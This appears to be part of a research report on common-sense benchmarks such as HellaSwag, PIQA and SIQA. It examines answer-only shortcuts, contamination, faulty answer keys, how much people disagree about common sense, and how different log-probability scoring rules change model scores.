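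The models' answers also tended to match. Without the context, all ten chose the right ending on 18% of the items. Independent guessing would produce this about once in a million items. At least one model was right on 75% of the items, compared with the 94% expected from ten independent guessers. On the remaining quarter, every model chose a wrong ending. Adversarial filtering was meant to produce wrong endings like these, which look at least as likely as the true one when the context is hidden.

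Removing the context lowered the models' scores more on the video captions than on the how-to articles from WikiHow. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that WikiHow's longer endings make the situation easier to work out.

Answer-only results also depend on the model and how it is tested, as well as the items. When Chizhov and colleagues listed the endings and asked the model to pick one by number, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% with the context and 70% without it. It kept about two-thirds of its margin over chance, similar to its share under probability scoring. OLMo 2 32B fell from 86% to 50% and kept 41% of its margin, compared with about 65% under probability scoring.

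### Had the models seen the answers before?

A model could also do well without the context because the test items were in its training data, which is called *contamination*. Chizhov and colleagues give reason to doubt that contamination explains their results. A model that had memorised the correct answers should mainly repeat those, but the models also repeated many wrong answers, and Pythia repeated more wrong answers than right ones.

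Chizhov and colleagues also measured how closely each validation item resembled its nearest neighbour among HellaSwag's practice items. If the models had learned from the practice items, their predictions should have changed less often on validation items with a close match. But the items on which predictions stayed the same were no closer to the practice items than the others were. This check could miss a model that had seen the validation items themselves, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out contamination where a developer keeps its training text secret. However, models with public training text behaved the same way.

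Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran a different check on HellaSwag and two other tests. They kept the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the right answer four times, so that only a model that had memorised the correct answer's letter could beat chance. Four models hardly ever did. The check would miss a model that had memorised the right ending but not its letter, so it too is good evidence against only one kind of contamination.

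### How much survives on each test

Chizhov and colleagues then ran Gemma 3 12B on four tests. The table adds the share of its margin that it kept.

| Test | Full item (%) | No context or question (%) | Share kept | Filler text instead (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 73% | 52.3 | 50% |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 74% | 71.4 | 59% |
| Global PIQA, English | 84.6 | 79.7 | 86% | 70.0 | 58% |
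| WinoGrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | none | 49.0 | none |

For HellaSwag, the calculation is (64.6 − 25) / (79.2 − 25), or 39.6 / 54.2. For PIQA, it is (77.1 − 50) / (86.4 − 50), or 27.1 / 36.4. Gemma's score had less room to fall on PIQA, where guessing between two options gets 50%, than on HellaSwag, where guessing among four gets 25%. Its smaller raw drop on PIQA (9.3 points, compared with 14.6 on HellaSwag) therefore doesn't show that PIQA depends less on the question.

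The shares for HellaSwag and PIQA are almost the same, even though a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong answers and people wrote PIQA's. Gemma could still choose between PIQA's human-written solutions without knowing the goal, even though they differ only slightly in wording. The share is higher for the English part of *Global PIQA*, but that part has only about 100 items, so the difference could easily be chance.

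Replacing the context with filler lowered Gemma's scores much more than removing it did. The filler was irrelevant Latin, which may have disturbed the model's probabilities as well as hiding the context. Either way, the 73% and 74% are not fixed properties of HellaSwag and PIQA.

WinoGrande's result also needs careful interpretation. The test passes an answer-only check almost automatically, because its options are usually single words or names, such as "Robert" and "Samuel", which give no clue about who had less time to get ready for school. Gemma also scored only 8.9 points above guessing on the full items. Li and colleagues used a harder check, in which the model saw the rest of the sentence after the name, and their largest model still scored only 50.8%.

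### Why SIQA looks different

Chizhov and colleagues did not include SIQA. The nearest equivalent is a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, who removed parts of the input to a fine-tuned BERT-Large and measured its accuracy on the development items.

| What BERT-Large was given | Accuracy on SIQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0 |
| Question and answers | 52.7 |
| Context and answers | 52.1 |
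| Answers only | 45.5 |

BERT kept about 37% of its margin over chance, (45.5 − 33.3) / (66.0 − 33.3). Removing the question lowered its accuracy as much as removing the context did, as one would expect when some of the wrong answers come from other questions about the same situation.

BERT's 37% is not strictly comparable with Gemma's 73% and 74%. BERT was trained on more than 33,000 SIQA items and could have learned how their writers tended to phrase right and wrong answers. Gemma had no such training, which should have made clues harder for it to use, but it is a much larger and newer model and can recognise unlikely statements that BERT would miss. The two figures don't show which difference matters more. A fairer comparison is with BERT-Large on SWAG, also after fine-tuning, where it kept more than twice as large a share.

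Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they gave the same models all the tests and scored them the same way. The models ranged in size from 44 million parameters to 280 billion, the largest being Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021.

| Test | 44M, full (%) | 44M, answer only (%) | Gopher, full (%) | Gopher, answer only (%) | Share Gopher kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 28.0 | 25.8 | 79.1 | 57.0 | 59% |
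| PIQA | 62.6 | 60.2 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 76% |
| SIQA | 42.0 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 18% |

SIQA's answers alone gave Gopher very little help, which supports the method of switching questions, but the answers are also too short to give a model much to judge. Gopher did poorly even on the full items, so its 18% is a share of a small margin.

### Larger models and the answer options

The three scores grew unevenly with model size, and so did the answer-only scores. From the smallest model to Gopher, the HellaSwag score rose by 51.1 points with the full question and 31.2 with only the answer options. The corresponding gains were 17.9 and 13.0 points on PIQA, and 8.2 and 0.8 on SIQA. Much of the gain on HellaSwag and most of the gain on PIQA therefore appeared even when the models saw only the options, but little of the gain on SIQA did.

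Li and colleagues argue that testers should look at the difference between the full and answer-only scores, since larger models also get better at exploiting clues in the answers. In the Gopher family, that difference grew with model size by 19.9 points on HellaSwag, 7.4 on SIQA and 4.9 on PIQA. HellaSwag still ranks first, but SIQA moves ahead of PIQA. On this measure, the larger models improved more at using a social situation than at using a practical goal.

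The weakness of subtraction is that informative options leave less room for the question to improve the score, even if the model understands the question perfectly. Gopher chose 73.2% of PIQA's solutions correctly without the goal, so seeing the goal could add at most 26.8 points. On SIQA, the gain could be as large as 63.7 points.

The newest SIQA figure comes from Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options for up to 1,000 items from each test. They let the models use any strategy and took the majority choice as the answer.

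| Test | Answer only, majority of three models (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84 | 79 |
| PIQA | 88 | 76 |
| SIQA | 52 | 28 |

SIQA remains the hardest of the three to answer blind, but 52% is far above both the guessing rate and Gopher's 36.3%, so its options contain useful information for a model that can compare them and reason about them. These figures can't be reliably converted into the share of accuracy that models keep without the question, because the paper reports full-item accuracy as an average of ten models, some of them much weaker. On HellaSwag, the three-model vote without the context was more accurate than the ten-model average with it, at 84% versus 78%.

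### Is it cheating to reject an impossible answer?

The wrong solution in PIQA's outdoor pillow item, blowing into a tin can and tying it off, will not work whatever the goal is. A model that rejects it without seeing the word "pillow" has used the knowledge of objects that PIQA is supposed to test. The same applies to the wrong solution in the egg item, which cannot create suction.

Chizhov and colleagues quote a wrong ending from HellaSwag in which a promise to improve the colour of a car seat is followed by a choice of four materials, all of them vinyl. A model can reject this ending for its repetition, without any knowledge of cars. An answer-only score does not distinguish this example from the one about the can.

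Chizhov and colleagues accept that people rule out implausible answers when they take tests, but argue that a wrong option should make sense when read alone and be wrong because of how it relates to the question. Another HellaSwag item comes closer to this standard. A man is sitting on a roof, and the wrong endings include wrapping a pair of skis and holding a Rubik's cube. Both are ordinary things to do, and only the scene makes them unlikely.

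The rule suits HellaSwag better than PIQA, because HellaSwag is meant to test what follows from a given scene. Knowing that a tin can doesn't inflate is physical common sense whether or not the model sees the goal. PIQA's 74% is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than HellaSwag's 73%. Some of PIQA's items may still contain artifacts, but the score alone is not enough to tell how many.

### Guessing the missing question

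A model might also infer the question from the options and answer that. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested this by having each model write a question to fit the options, then choose an answer to its own question. As a control, they replaced the model's question with a random one from the same test.

The invented questions worked better than the random ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. On HellaSwag, three of the four models scored higher with a context they invented than with the endings alone. The exception, Llama 2 70B, had the highest answer-only score, at 58.5%.

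The researchers then read some of the questions Llama had invented for ARC, a test of school science. They looked at 43 cases in which one of the options answered the invented question and Llama had chosen the correct answer to the original question. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original. So the models sometimes recovered the question, but not often enough to explain their whole answer-only score. HellaSwag's contexts were too hard to interpret for the researchers to do the same comparison, so the 42% can't be assumed to hold for HellaSwag.

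Newer models are better at this. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When these models guessed the missing question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the correct answer, but only 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

The researchers also found poor strategies for answering without the question. In one item, the question was what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, and its written reasoning was that only the engine didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, Gemini chose the bottle. This is a useful way to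 investigate a single item if the written reasoning reflects how the model really chose. The reasoning passed several checks, but the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

In the 2026 audit, Balepur and colleagues applied the same idea to HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the key without seeing the question and failed to guess it. The figure fell from 84% to 14% for HellaSwag, from 88% to 20% for PIQA and from 52% to 23% for SIQA, which moved SIQA from the least affected of the three to the most.

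This reversal is somewhat uncertain because the order depends on the model. GPT-5 alone gave 31% for both HellaSwag and PIQA and 22% for SIQA. A language model was also used to check whether each guessed question matched the original, and any question counted as a match if its answer would probably help with the original.

A more serious problem with HellaSwag is that a model could pick the only well-written ending and invent a beginning to suit it, since the instructions asked it to find the answer first and then guess the question. That beginning would often resemble the real one, because the ending came from the same passage. The item would then pass the audit even though the model had solved it by noticing that the other endings were badly written. The 14% is therefore best read as a low estimate, and the 84% as a high one.

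### Do models ignore a question they can see?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is correct for one of the questions. A model that uses only the options gives the same answer to both questions and gets exactly one right, so it can't score above 50%.

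They built 820 such questions from six datasets, including PIQA and SIQA but not HellaSwag. A program searched for pairs of items in which each item's correct answer closely matched one of the other's wrong answers. They then ranked 12 models on the original items and on the pairs. If a model ranked high because of clues in the options, it should have ranked lower on the pairs.

No model fell far in the rankings, which had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 when the models saw five solved examples and 0.91 when they saw ten. Kendall's coefficient is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The 12 models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs switched order with five examples and about three with ten.

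This is good evidence that no model depended on the options much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence that they all used the question properly, since the ranking would also stay the same if every model relied on the options equally. It may also reveal little about PIQA, because the method needs answers that recur in different items, which is plausible for SIQA's short phrases but unlikely for PIQA's solutions of about 21 words.

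The 2026 audit likewise found that removing the items with shortcuts did not change the order of ten models across 12 tests. Their scores ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 88% for GPT-5. Six scored between 82% and 88%, so the order held even among models with fairly similar scores.

Chizhov and colleagues, HellaSwag's harshest critics in this report, also grant that its scores are of some use. The ending marked correct is still the most plausible one in the great majority of items, and combining the scores with other tests can give useful rankings. They object to choosing the best model on HellaSwag alone and saying it has the most common sense. Their objection matters most when two models are only a point or two apart, because being slightly better at spotting bad endings could account for the whole difference.

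## Faulty items and questions on which people disagree

A model loses a point whenever its answer differs from the key, even if the key is wrong or another option is just as good. The answer counted as correct is the ending a person wrote in HellaSwag, the solution its writer meant to work in PIQA, and the answer most workers chose in SIQA. Each method produces its own kind of faulty item, and the number of such items limits how high a meaningful score can be.

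### What two language models found wrong with HellaSwag

HellaSwag's validation set has 10,042 items, which is a lot to check by hand, so researchers had language models label the faults. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *What the HellaSwag?*, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a new list of faults for a revised version of the paper.

| Fault | Claude, all items (%) | Claude, video items (%) | Claude, WikiHow items (%) | Gemini, all items (%) |
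|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in a wrong ending | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 68.6 |
| Another ending as good as the key | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Wrong key | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Claude and Gemini agree that about 85% of the items have at least one nonsensical wrong ending, which is unsurprising for a 2018 text generator. They agree much less about the faults that could lower a good model's score. Claude found wrong answer keys and wrong endings as good as the correct one about three times as often as Gemini did. Both models had the answer key, which probably made them more likely to accept the keyed ending, so the figures for wrong keys may be too low.

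Some of the labels are doubtful for other reasons. Claude found language errors in the contexts of 95.7% of the video items, compared with 12.9% of the WikiHow items. The context of a video item usually stops in mid-sentence, as in "A man is sitting on a roof. He", and Claude may have counted this as an error. This explanation is likelier than the paper's, which attributes the errors to the original GPT, because GPT wrote only the wrong endings and people wrote the video captions.

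Estimates of how many items are faulty depend heavily on what counts as a fault. Edwin Chen put the share at 36% in a 2023 blog post, after checking 300 items. Claude rated only 4.9% of the validation items as high quality, which would make the other 95% faulty in some way. Sampling error in Chen's 300 items could explain only about five percentage points of the difference.

Two people also labelled 100 of the items, and their answers support some of Gemini's labels better than others. They chose the same best ending for 86% of the items, and each agreed with Gemini's choice even more often (89% and 95%). But they agreed on whether a wrong ending was nonsense for only 40% of the items, which is less than chance would produce. On that question, one of them agreed with Gemini for 79% of the items and the other for 47%, so the 85% in the table reflects one standard of nonsense among several.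 They hardly ever named the same endings as equally good alternatives to the best one, so the 8.0% is a rough indication at best. Chizhov and colleagues call that label largely subjective and leave it out of their further analysis.

### How faults change HellaSwag scores

A fault can make an item harder or easier, depending on which ending contains it. The table gives the accuracy of a small and a large model under probability scoring, using the revised paper's labels.

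| Items | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Qwen 2.5 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 84 |
| Incoherent right ending | 38 | 59 |
| Language errors in the right ending | 52 | 79 |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 65 | 86 |
| Nonsense in a wrong ending | 64 | 86 |

Nonsense in a wrong ending seems to help by only two points, but this is misleading because 85.1% of the items have that fault and so dominate the overall score. If Llama scores 62% on everything and 64% on those items, its score on the remaining 14.9% must be about

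(62 − 0.851 × 64) / 0.149 = 51%

The same calculation gives Qwen about 73%. Both models therefore do about 13 points better when at least one wrong ending is nonsense, although rounding in the published figures makes the gap uncertain by several points. Some of the gap also comes from the source of the items, because WikiHow items more often have nonsensical endings and models score higher on them than on the video items anyway.

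Chizhov and colleagues used Claude's labels to make a cleaned version called GoldenSwag. They removed

- items with nonsense or language errors in the context or the right ending, or with language errors in a wrong ending,
- items where Claude disagreed with the key, found another ending equally good or found every ending implausible, along with six it refused to label on ethical grounds,
- items whose longest and shortest endings differed in length by more than 30%, or by more than 15% if the longest was correct, and
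- items that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the context.

The length rule exists because models tend to favour long endings. Llama scored 72% when the longest ending was the right one and 59% when it was not. After all four steps, 1,525 items remained, 15% of the original set. Nonsense in a wrong ending was the most common fault, but it was not a reason for removal. Removing every item with this fault would have left about 1,550 before the other steps.

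On GoldenSwag, the small models' scores fell and the large models' scores rose. Without the context, the small models did worse than guessing. This does not prove that the clues in the endings are gone, because the last filtering step had deleted items that most of these same ten models could answer without the context. Their no-context scores on the remaining items were bound to be poor. A model that took no part in the selection would be a fairer check.

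### SIQA's doubtful keys

Two examples in the SIQA paper show how easily a social question can go wrong. In one, Robin plays a hero in the school play, in a struggle to the death with an angry villain. The question is how others would feel afterwards, and the answer counted as correct is that they are hopeful Robin will succeed, but by then the struggle is over and there is nothing left to hope for. In the other, Sydney wakes up ready to start the day and gets dressed, and the question is what Sydney will want to do next. Going to bed is clearly wrong, but going to the pool and going to work both make sense, depending on whether Sydney has the day off.

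In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in all 1,954 SIQA development items. Two researchers, supervised by a senior colleague, reviewed each item and flagged 576 (29.5%). Of these, 361 had problems of meaning, such as an answer about the wrong person, events in an impossible order or a question too vague to have one best answer. Another 130 had unrealistic or socially odd answers, and 85 had problems of form, such as duplicated or incomplete text. Removing the flagged items left a cleaned set of 1,378.

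The table shows how five models did before and after the cleaning. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. GPT-4, for example, missed about 371 items in the full set but only 138 in the cleaned set, so the other 233 mistakes were on flagged items.

| Model | All items (%) | Cleaned items (%) | Flagged items (%) | Share of its mistakes on flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
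| GPT-3 | 56 | 63 | 39 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 80 | 49 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 79 | 52 | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 90 | 59 | 63% |
| o1 | 80 | 92 | 51 | 72% |

Flagged items make up less than a third of the test but account for almost three-quarters of o1's mistakes. Better models make a larger share of their mistakes on doubtful items. GPT-4's one-point lead over o1 on the full test came entirely from items that the reviewers considered faulty. But Gevers and Daelemans found that models mostly rank in the same order on the cleaned versions of SIQA and HellaSwag as on the originals.

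A flagged item does not necessarily have a wrong key. Sap and colleagues found that people chose the key on 86.9% of a sample of development items. Even if those people answered every unflagged item correctly, they would have needed to choose the key on about 56% of the flagged ones to reach that score, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Many of the flagged items are badly worded but still answerable.

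The cleaned scores may also be slightly too high. Mousavi and colleagues describe using the models' answers to find suspicious items, and reviewers who know that a model missed an item may look harder for a fault in it. Mousavi and colleagues also write that o1's 92% surpasses human accuracy, but the human figure comes from the uncleaned test, and people would presumably do better on the cleaned items too.

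Even after cleaning, all five models' scores varied noticeably between wordings when GPT-4o reworded each remaining item five times. The researchers checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the others may have changed the items' meaning.

An earlier experiment that Mousavi and colleagues cite found similar problems without asking people to look for faults. People rated the plausibility of individual answers, giving 5,000 ratings across 250 items from SIQA and CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense. In more than 20% of the items, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct. Many of these items had an ambiguous question or answers that did not fit it. People were also less likely to agree on the best answer when the top two ratings were close, and ratings were closer together on SIQA than on CommonsenseQA. An item like the one about Sydney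 can therefore be free of errors and still have no answer that most people clearly prefer.

### PIQA items where both solutions work

Some of the solutions marked wrong in PIQA would also work. In the item about keeping a house's clocks accurate, the solution marked correct may only be the more convenient one. Convenience depends on what people own and what they mind doing. Someone fond of old wind-up clocks would not want to replace them with digital ones. A model that picks the less convenient solution has not necessarily misunderstood any physics.

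Chizhov and colleagues used Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to find language errors in PIQA. Gemma 3 12B did better on items with an error in the wrong solution, much as models do on HellaSwag. Unlike on HellaSwag, it also did better when the right solution had an error. The researchers suggest that the same items often have errors in both solutions. This is plausible because PIQA's paired solutions are often nearly identical, so a typing mistake in one would usually appear in the other.

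Counting language errors does not show how many items have two workable solutions. The revised PIQA that Gevers and Daelemans tested does not deal with such items directly either, because its makers reworded the items instead of removing doubtful ones.

### How much common sense people share

An item can be well written and still divide people. A "noise audit" of two other common-sense tests measured how much such disagreement matters. In one test, ComVE, the task is to judge whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple" are plausible. A group of 244 crowd workers relabelled its 2,000 sentences, so that each sentence received five new labels. Six people in a more controlled setting labelled the other test, which covers situations such as a camping trip or a visit to the dentist.

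In the audit, the researchers distinguished some people's general tendency to accept more answers than others from disagreement about particular items. To score people, they treated each person in turn as the test-taker and used the others' most common answer as the key. Estimates of human performance changed by almost 10% in some cases depending on the labels used, and ChatGPT's by more than 4%. These changes are large compared with the one- or two-point gaps that often separate models. The audit's two tests are not among the three compared here, so the size of the effect may differ on those.

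Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, question the idea of a single correct answer. They used 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 statements, with about 23 people rating each. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. A statement scores high if people agree about it and know that they agree.

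Of 22 people, 19 agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" and 3 did not, so its consensus is (19 − 3) / 22, or 73%. Its awareness is 95%, because 21 of the 22 correctly expected most others to agree. The statement's score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the statements' scores in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.60. Chance explains part of the disagreement between the halves, because each had only about a dozen ratings per statement. A standard correction for doubling the number of raters, 2*r* / (1 + *r*), raises the correlation to 0.75. Even so, people evidently differ a good deal in what they find obvious.

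Statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. This fits with people scoring lower on SIQA than on PIQA, but it is only indirect evidence. Many of the social statements were sayings about justice or misfortune, which are more debatable than a SIQA question about whether Alex will want to mop up a spill. Agreeing with a statement is also a different task from choosing the best of three answers.

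Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single figure for "human performance" makes little sense and that testers should instead report where a model falls in the range of human scores. By this measure, the best of their 35 models did better than 64.5% of the participants, and 25 fell below the human median. They argue that a high score on an ordinary benchmark shows only that a model resembles the people who set the answer key. That criticism applies less to SIQA, where the key was a majority's choice, than to a test whose key came from one person.

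### Where the human scores come from

The human scores look like three measurements of the same thing, but the researchers selected the items and the people differently.

| Test | Human score (%) | Who answered | How the makers had selected the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6 | Crowd workers | Kept those where workers agreed most clearly on the true ending |
| PIQA | 94.9 | Majority vote of workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task | Removed those on which checkers disagreed |
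| SIQA | 86.9 (development), 84.4 (test) | Three new workers, on 900 items from each set | Dropped those without a majority for any answer |

SIQA had the loosest rule for keeping items, since an item could stay even if a large minority preferred another answer. Sap and colleagues also don't mention a qualifying task or a majority vote when they describe how they measured the human score.

A majority vote can make a big difference. Suppose that three people each choose the key on a share *q* of two-option items and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with a probability of

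*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 85%, the majority scores 93.9%. Voting alone could thus turn a score like SIQA's into one like PIQA's.

A majority vote corrects individual mistakes only if they are slips, such as misreading a word. Suppose instead that everybody is certain of the keyed answer on 70% of the items and finds both options equally good on the other 30%. Each person scores 85%, and so does the majority, because its choice on the ambiguous items is also a guess. Without individual workers' answers, it is impossible to say how much of the ten-point gap between PIQA and SIQA comes from carelessness and how much from ambiguity.

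Individual people also seem to score somewhat below 95.6% on HellaSwag. They scored 90% on the original items in the *PerCoR* experiment. Gemini nearly always chose the ending marked correct, and the two people who checked its labels agreed with its choice of best ending 89% and 95% of the time. These samples are small, but a typical person may well score closer to 90%.

People see all the options at once, while many tests of models score each option separately. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) argues that much of the apparent gap between models and people on SIQA comes from this difference alone.

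### What a gain near the ceiling can mean

Once a model answers nearly all the clear items correctly, it can improve only on the doubtful ones. Let *f* be the share of items with doubtful keys, *u* the model's accuracy on the clear items and *v* how often it picks the key on the doubtful ones. Its score is then

(1 − *f*) × *u* + *f* × *v*

For SIQA, the audit's 29.5% can serve as a rough value of *f*. A model that got every clear item right and picked the key on half of the doubtful ones would score about 85%. That is close to the human scores and to the 86.6% scored by the best open model that Ettinger and colleagues tested. To reach 90%, the model would have to pick the key on 66% of the doubtful items.

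A model can match SIQA's answer key on a disputed question in at least three ways, and its score is the same for each. It may know what most people would say, which is legitimate because the key is the answer most workers chose. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of common sense awareness. But a model fine-tuned on more than 33,000 SIQA items can also pick up the habits of the workers who wrote and checked them, such as a preference for kind or conventional answers. A model that saw the development items during training may just remember the keys.

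HellaSwag's key is harder to justify, because nobody voted on it. If two endings are equally good, the right one is whichever a person wrote, and a model can't identify it by understanding the scene. Gemini labelled 8.0% of the items as having an equally good alternative and 1.1% as having a wrong key. A model with perfect understanding that chose at random between two good endings would lose about 4 points on the first group and 1 on the second, for a score of about 95%, close to GPT-4's 95.3%.

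Claude's labels, 21.1% and 3.7%, would put the same limit at about 86%, far below GPT-4's score. Either Claude too often called endings equally good, or GPT-4 could identify which of two good endings a person had written.

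## How scoring rules change the results

Many testers rate each option separately, using the probabilities that the model gives to the option's words, and count the highest-rated option as the model's answer. There are several ways to turn those probabilities into one number, and the method chosen can change the same model's HellaSwag score by almost 20 points.

### Four ways to rate an option

Let *x* be the context and question, and let *y* be an option with *n* tokens and *c* characters. The common ratings are

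total = Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

mean per token = total / *n*

mean per character = total / *c*

gain = total − Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *u*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *u* is a neutral text such as "Answer:". Some testers divide by bytes instead of characters, which makes almost no difference in English. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a total closer to zero means a more probable option.

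Scoring options by total log-probability penalizes long ones, because each extra token lowers the total. Dividing by length corrects this but can end up favoring long options. Li and colleagues found that the mean per token tends to be higher for longer answers, since later words are easier to predict with more text before them.

The gain measures how much more probable the question makes an option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version of it for answers that can be worded in several ways. One example in the paper asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". The gain compensates by comparing the probability of "whirlpool bath" given the question with how probable the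 phrase is without it.

An invented item in SIQA's format, with made-up probabilities, shows how the ratings can disagree. Jo has knocked over a stranger's coffee, and the question is what Jo will want to do next. The correct answer is to buy the stranger another coffee.

| | leave | buy the stranger another coffee | go out and do it all over again | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 5 | 8 | |
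| Characters | 5 | 31 | 31 | |
| Total | −4.0 | −10.0 | −13.0 | leave |
| Mean per token | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 | go out… |
| Mean per character | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.42 | buy… |
| Total without the question | −6.0 | −21.0 | −16.0 | |
| Gain | 2.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | buy… |

"Leave" has the highest total because it is a single common word. The stock phrase has the highest mean per token because "again" is easy to guess after "do it all over". The phrase has as many characters as the correct answer but more tokens, so it loses its advantage when the tester divides the total by characters instead of tokens. The correct answer has by far the largest gain, because few people write about buying a stranger another coffee unless something happened to the first.

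### Why length matters most on HellaSwag

These differences can be largest on HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues found that the longest and shortest options of an item differ in length by an average of 43% in HellaSwag and 8% in PIQA, where the two solutions often differ by only a word or two. They did not measure SIQA. Its right and wrong answers have almost the same average length, but they are so short that one more word is a large relative change. For example, "mop up" is less than half as long as "run around in the mess".

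When endings were scored by their mean log-probability per token, Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of HellaSwag items correctly if the correct ending was the longest and 59% if it was not. The 13-point difference fits a preference for long endings, although the two groups of items may also differ in other ways. Such a preference leads a model to get some items right because the correct ending is long and others wrong because an incorrect ending is longer. It does not make HellaSwag easier overall, because the correct ending is the longest in only 23% of items. A model that always chose the longest ending would do slightly worse than guessing.

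Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Chizhov and colleagues found that an ending's total log-probability and its mean log-probability per byte also varied with length on HellaSwag. The total fell as endings got longer.

### How far the choice moves each score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared all four ratings on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy.

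| Rating | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | SIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 57.5 | 76.8 | 51.5 |
| Mean per token | 73.0 | 77.3 | 56.2 |
| Mean per character | 74.5 | 77.6 | 57.4 |
| Gain | 61.2 | 64.1 | 53.0 |

Switching from the total to the mean per character adds 17.0 points on HellaSwag, 5.9 on SIQA and 0.8 on PIQA, roughly as the options' lengths would suggest. The average model scores 19 points higher on PIQA than on HellaSwag with the total, but only 3 points higher with the mean per character.

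In an older experiment, first released in 2021, Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Gopher family. They varied how answers were rated, how the prompt was worded and whether the rating covered the question as well as the answer. These changes also affected HellaSwag the most, but PIQA was second and SIQA was affected much less.

| Test | Worst choices (%) | Best choices (%) | Difference (points) |
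|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8 | 70.5 | 19.7 |
| PIQA | 62.5 | 78.7 | 16.2 |
| SIQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 4.6 |

They varied one kind of choice at a time, so an untested combination could give a wider range. The choice of rating mattered most overall. The large difference on PIQA probably comes from the gain rating, which also scored far below the other ratings on PIQA in the comparison by Gu and colleagues. On SIQA, however, the largest effect came from turning the question into the start of a sentence, so that "How would you describe Tracy?" became "Tracy is". Careful choices also raised GPT-2's SIQA score to 46.7%, from 41.1% in an earlier paper, and a reader might easily have credited that increase to a better model.

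The gain does poorly on HellaSwag and PIQA, probably for different reasons. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3 on HellaSwag and got 77.2% with the mean per token but only 53.5% with the gain. They concluded that HellaSwag depends more on whether an ending makes sense on its own than on whether it suits the context, which they attributed to the machine-written endings. The gain subtracts the part of the probability that reflects how natural an ending is on its own. On PIQA, the same subtraction can remove real knowledge, such as the fact that a tin can doesn't inflate.

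Researchers therefore disagree about which rating to use. Gu and colleagues mostly choose the one that gives the highest accuracy. To allow for clues in the options, Li and colleagues recommend either using the gain or reporting the mean per token beside the answer-only score. Reporting both scores seems better, at least for PIQA, because it shows how much the question adds without discarding what a model knows about the options.

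### Naming a letter instead

In the *letter format*, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Every answer is one letter long, so the scores need no correction for length. The model can also compare the options, as people do. But it has to link each letter to the text beside it, which is a separate skill.

Gu and colleagues ran the same 15 models in both formats. The log-likelihood columns below use the mean per character.

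| Model | HellaSwag, log-likelihood (%) | HellaSwag, letter (%) | PIQA, log-likelihood (%) | PIQA, letter (%) | SIQA, log-likelihood (%) | SIQA, letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 79.0 | 27.7 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 33.9 |
| OLMo 7B, original | 78.1 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 35.1 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 80.1 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 | 63.8 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
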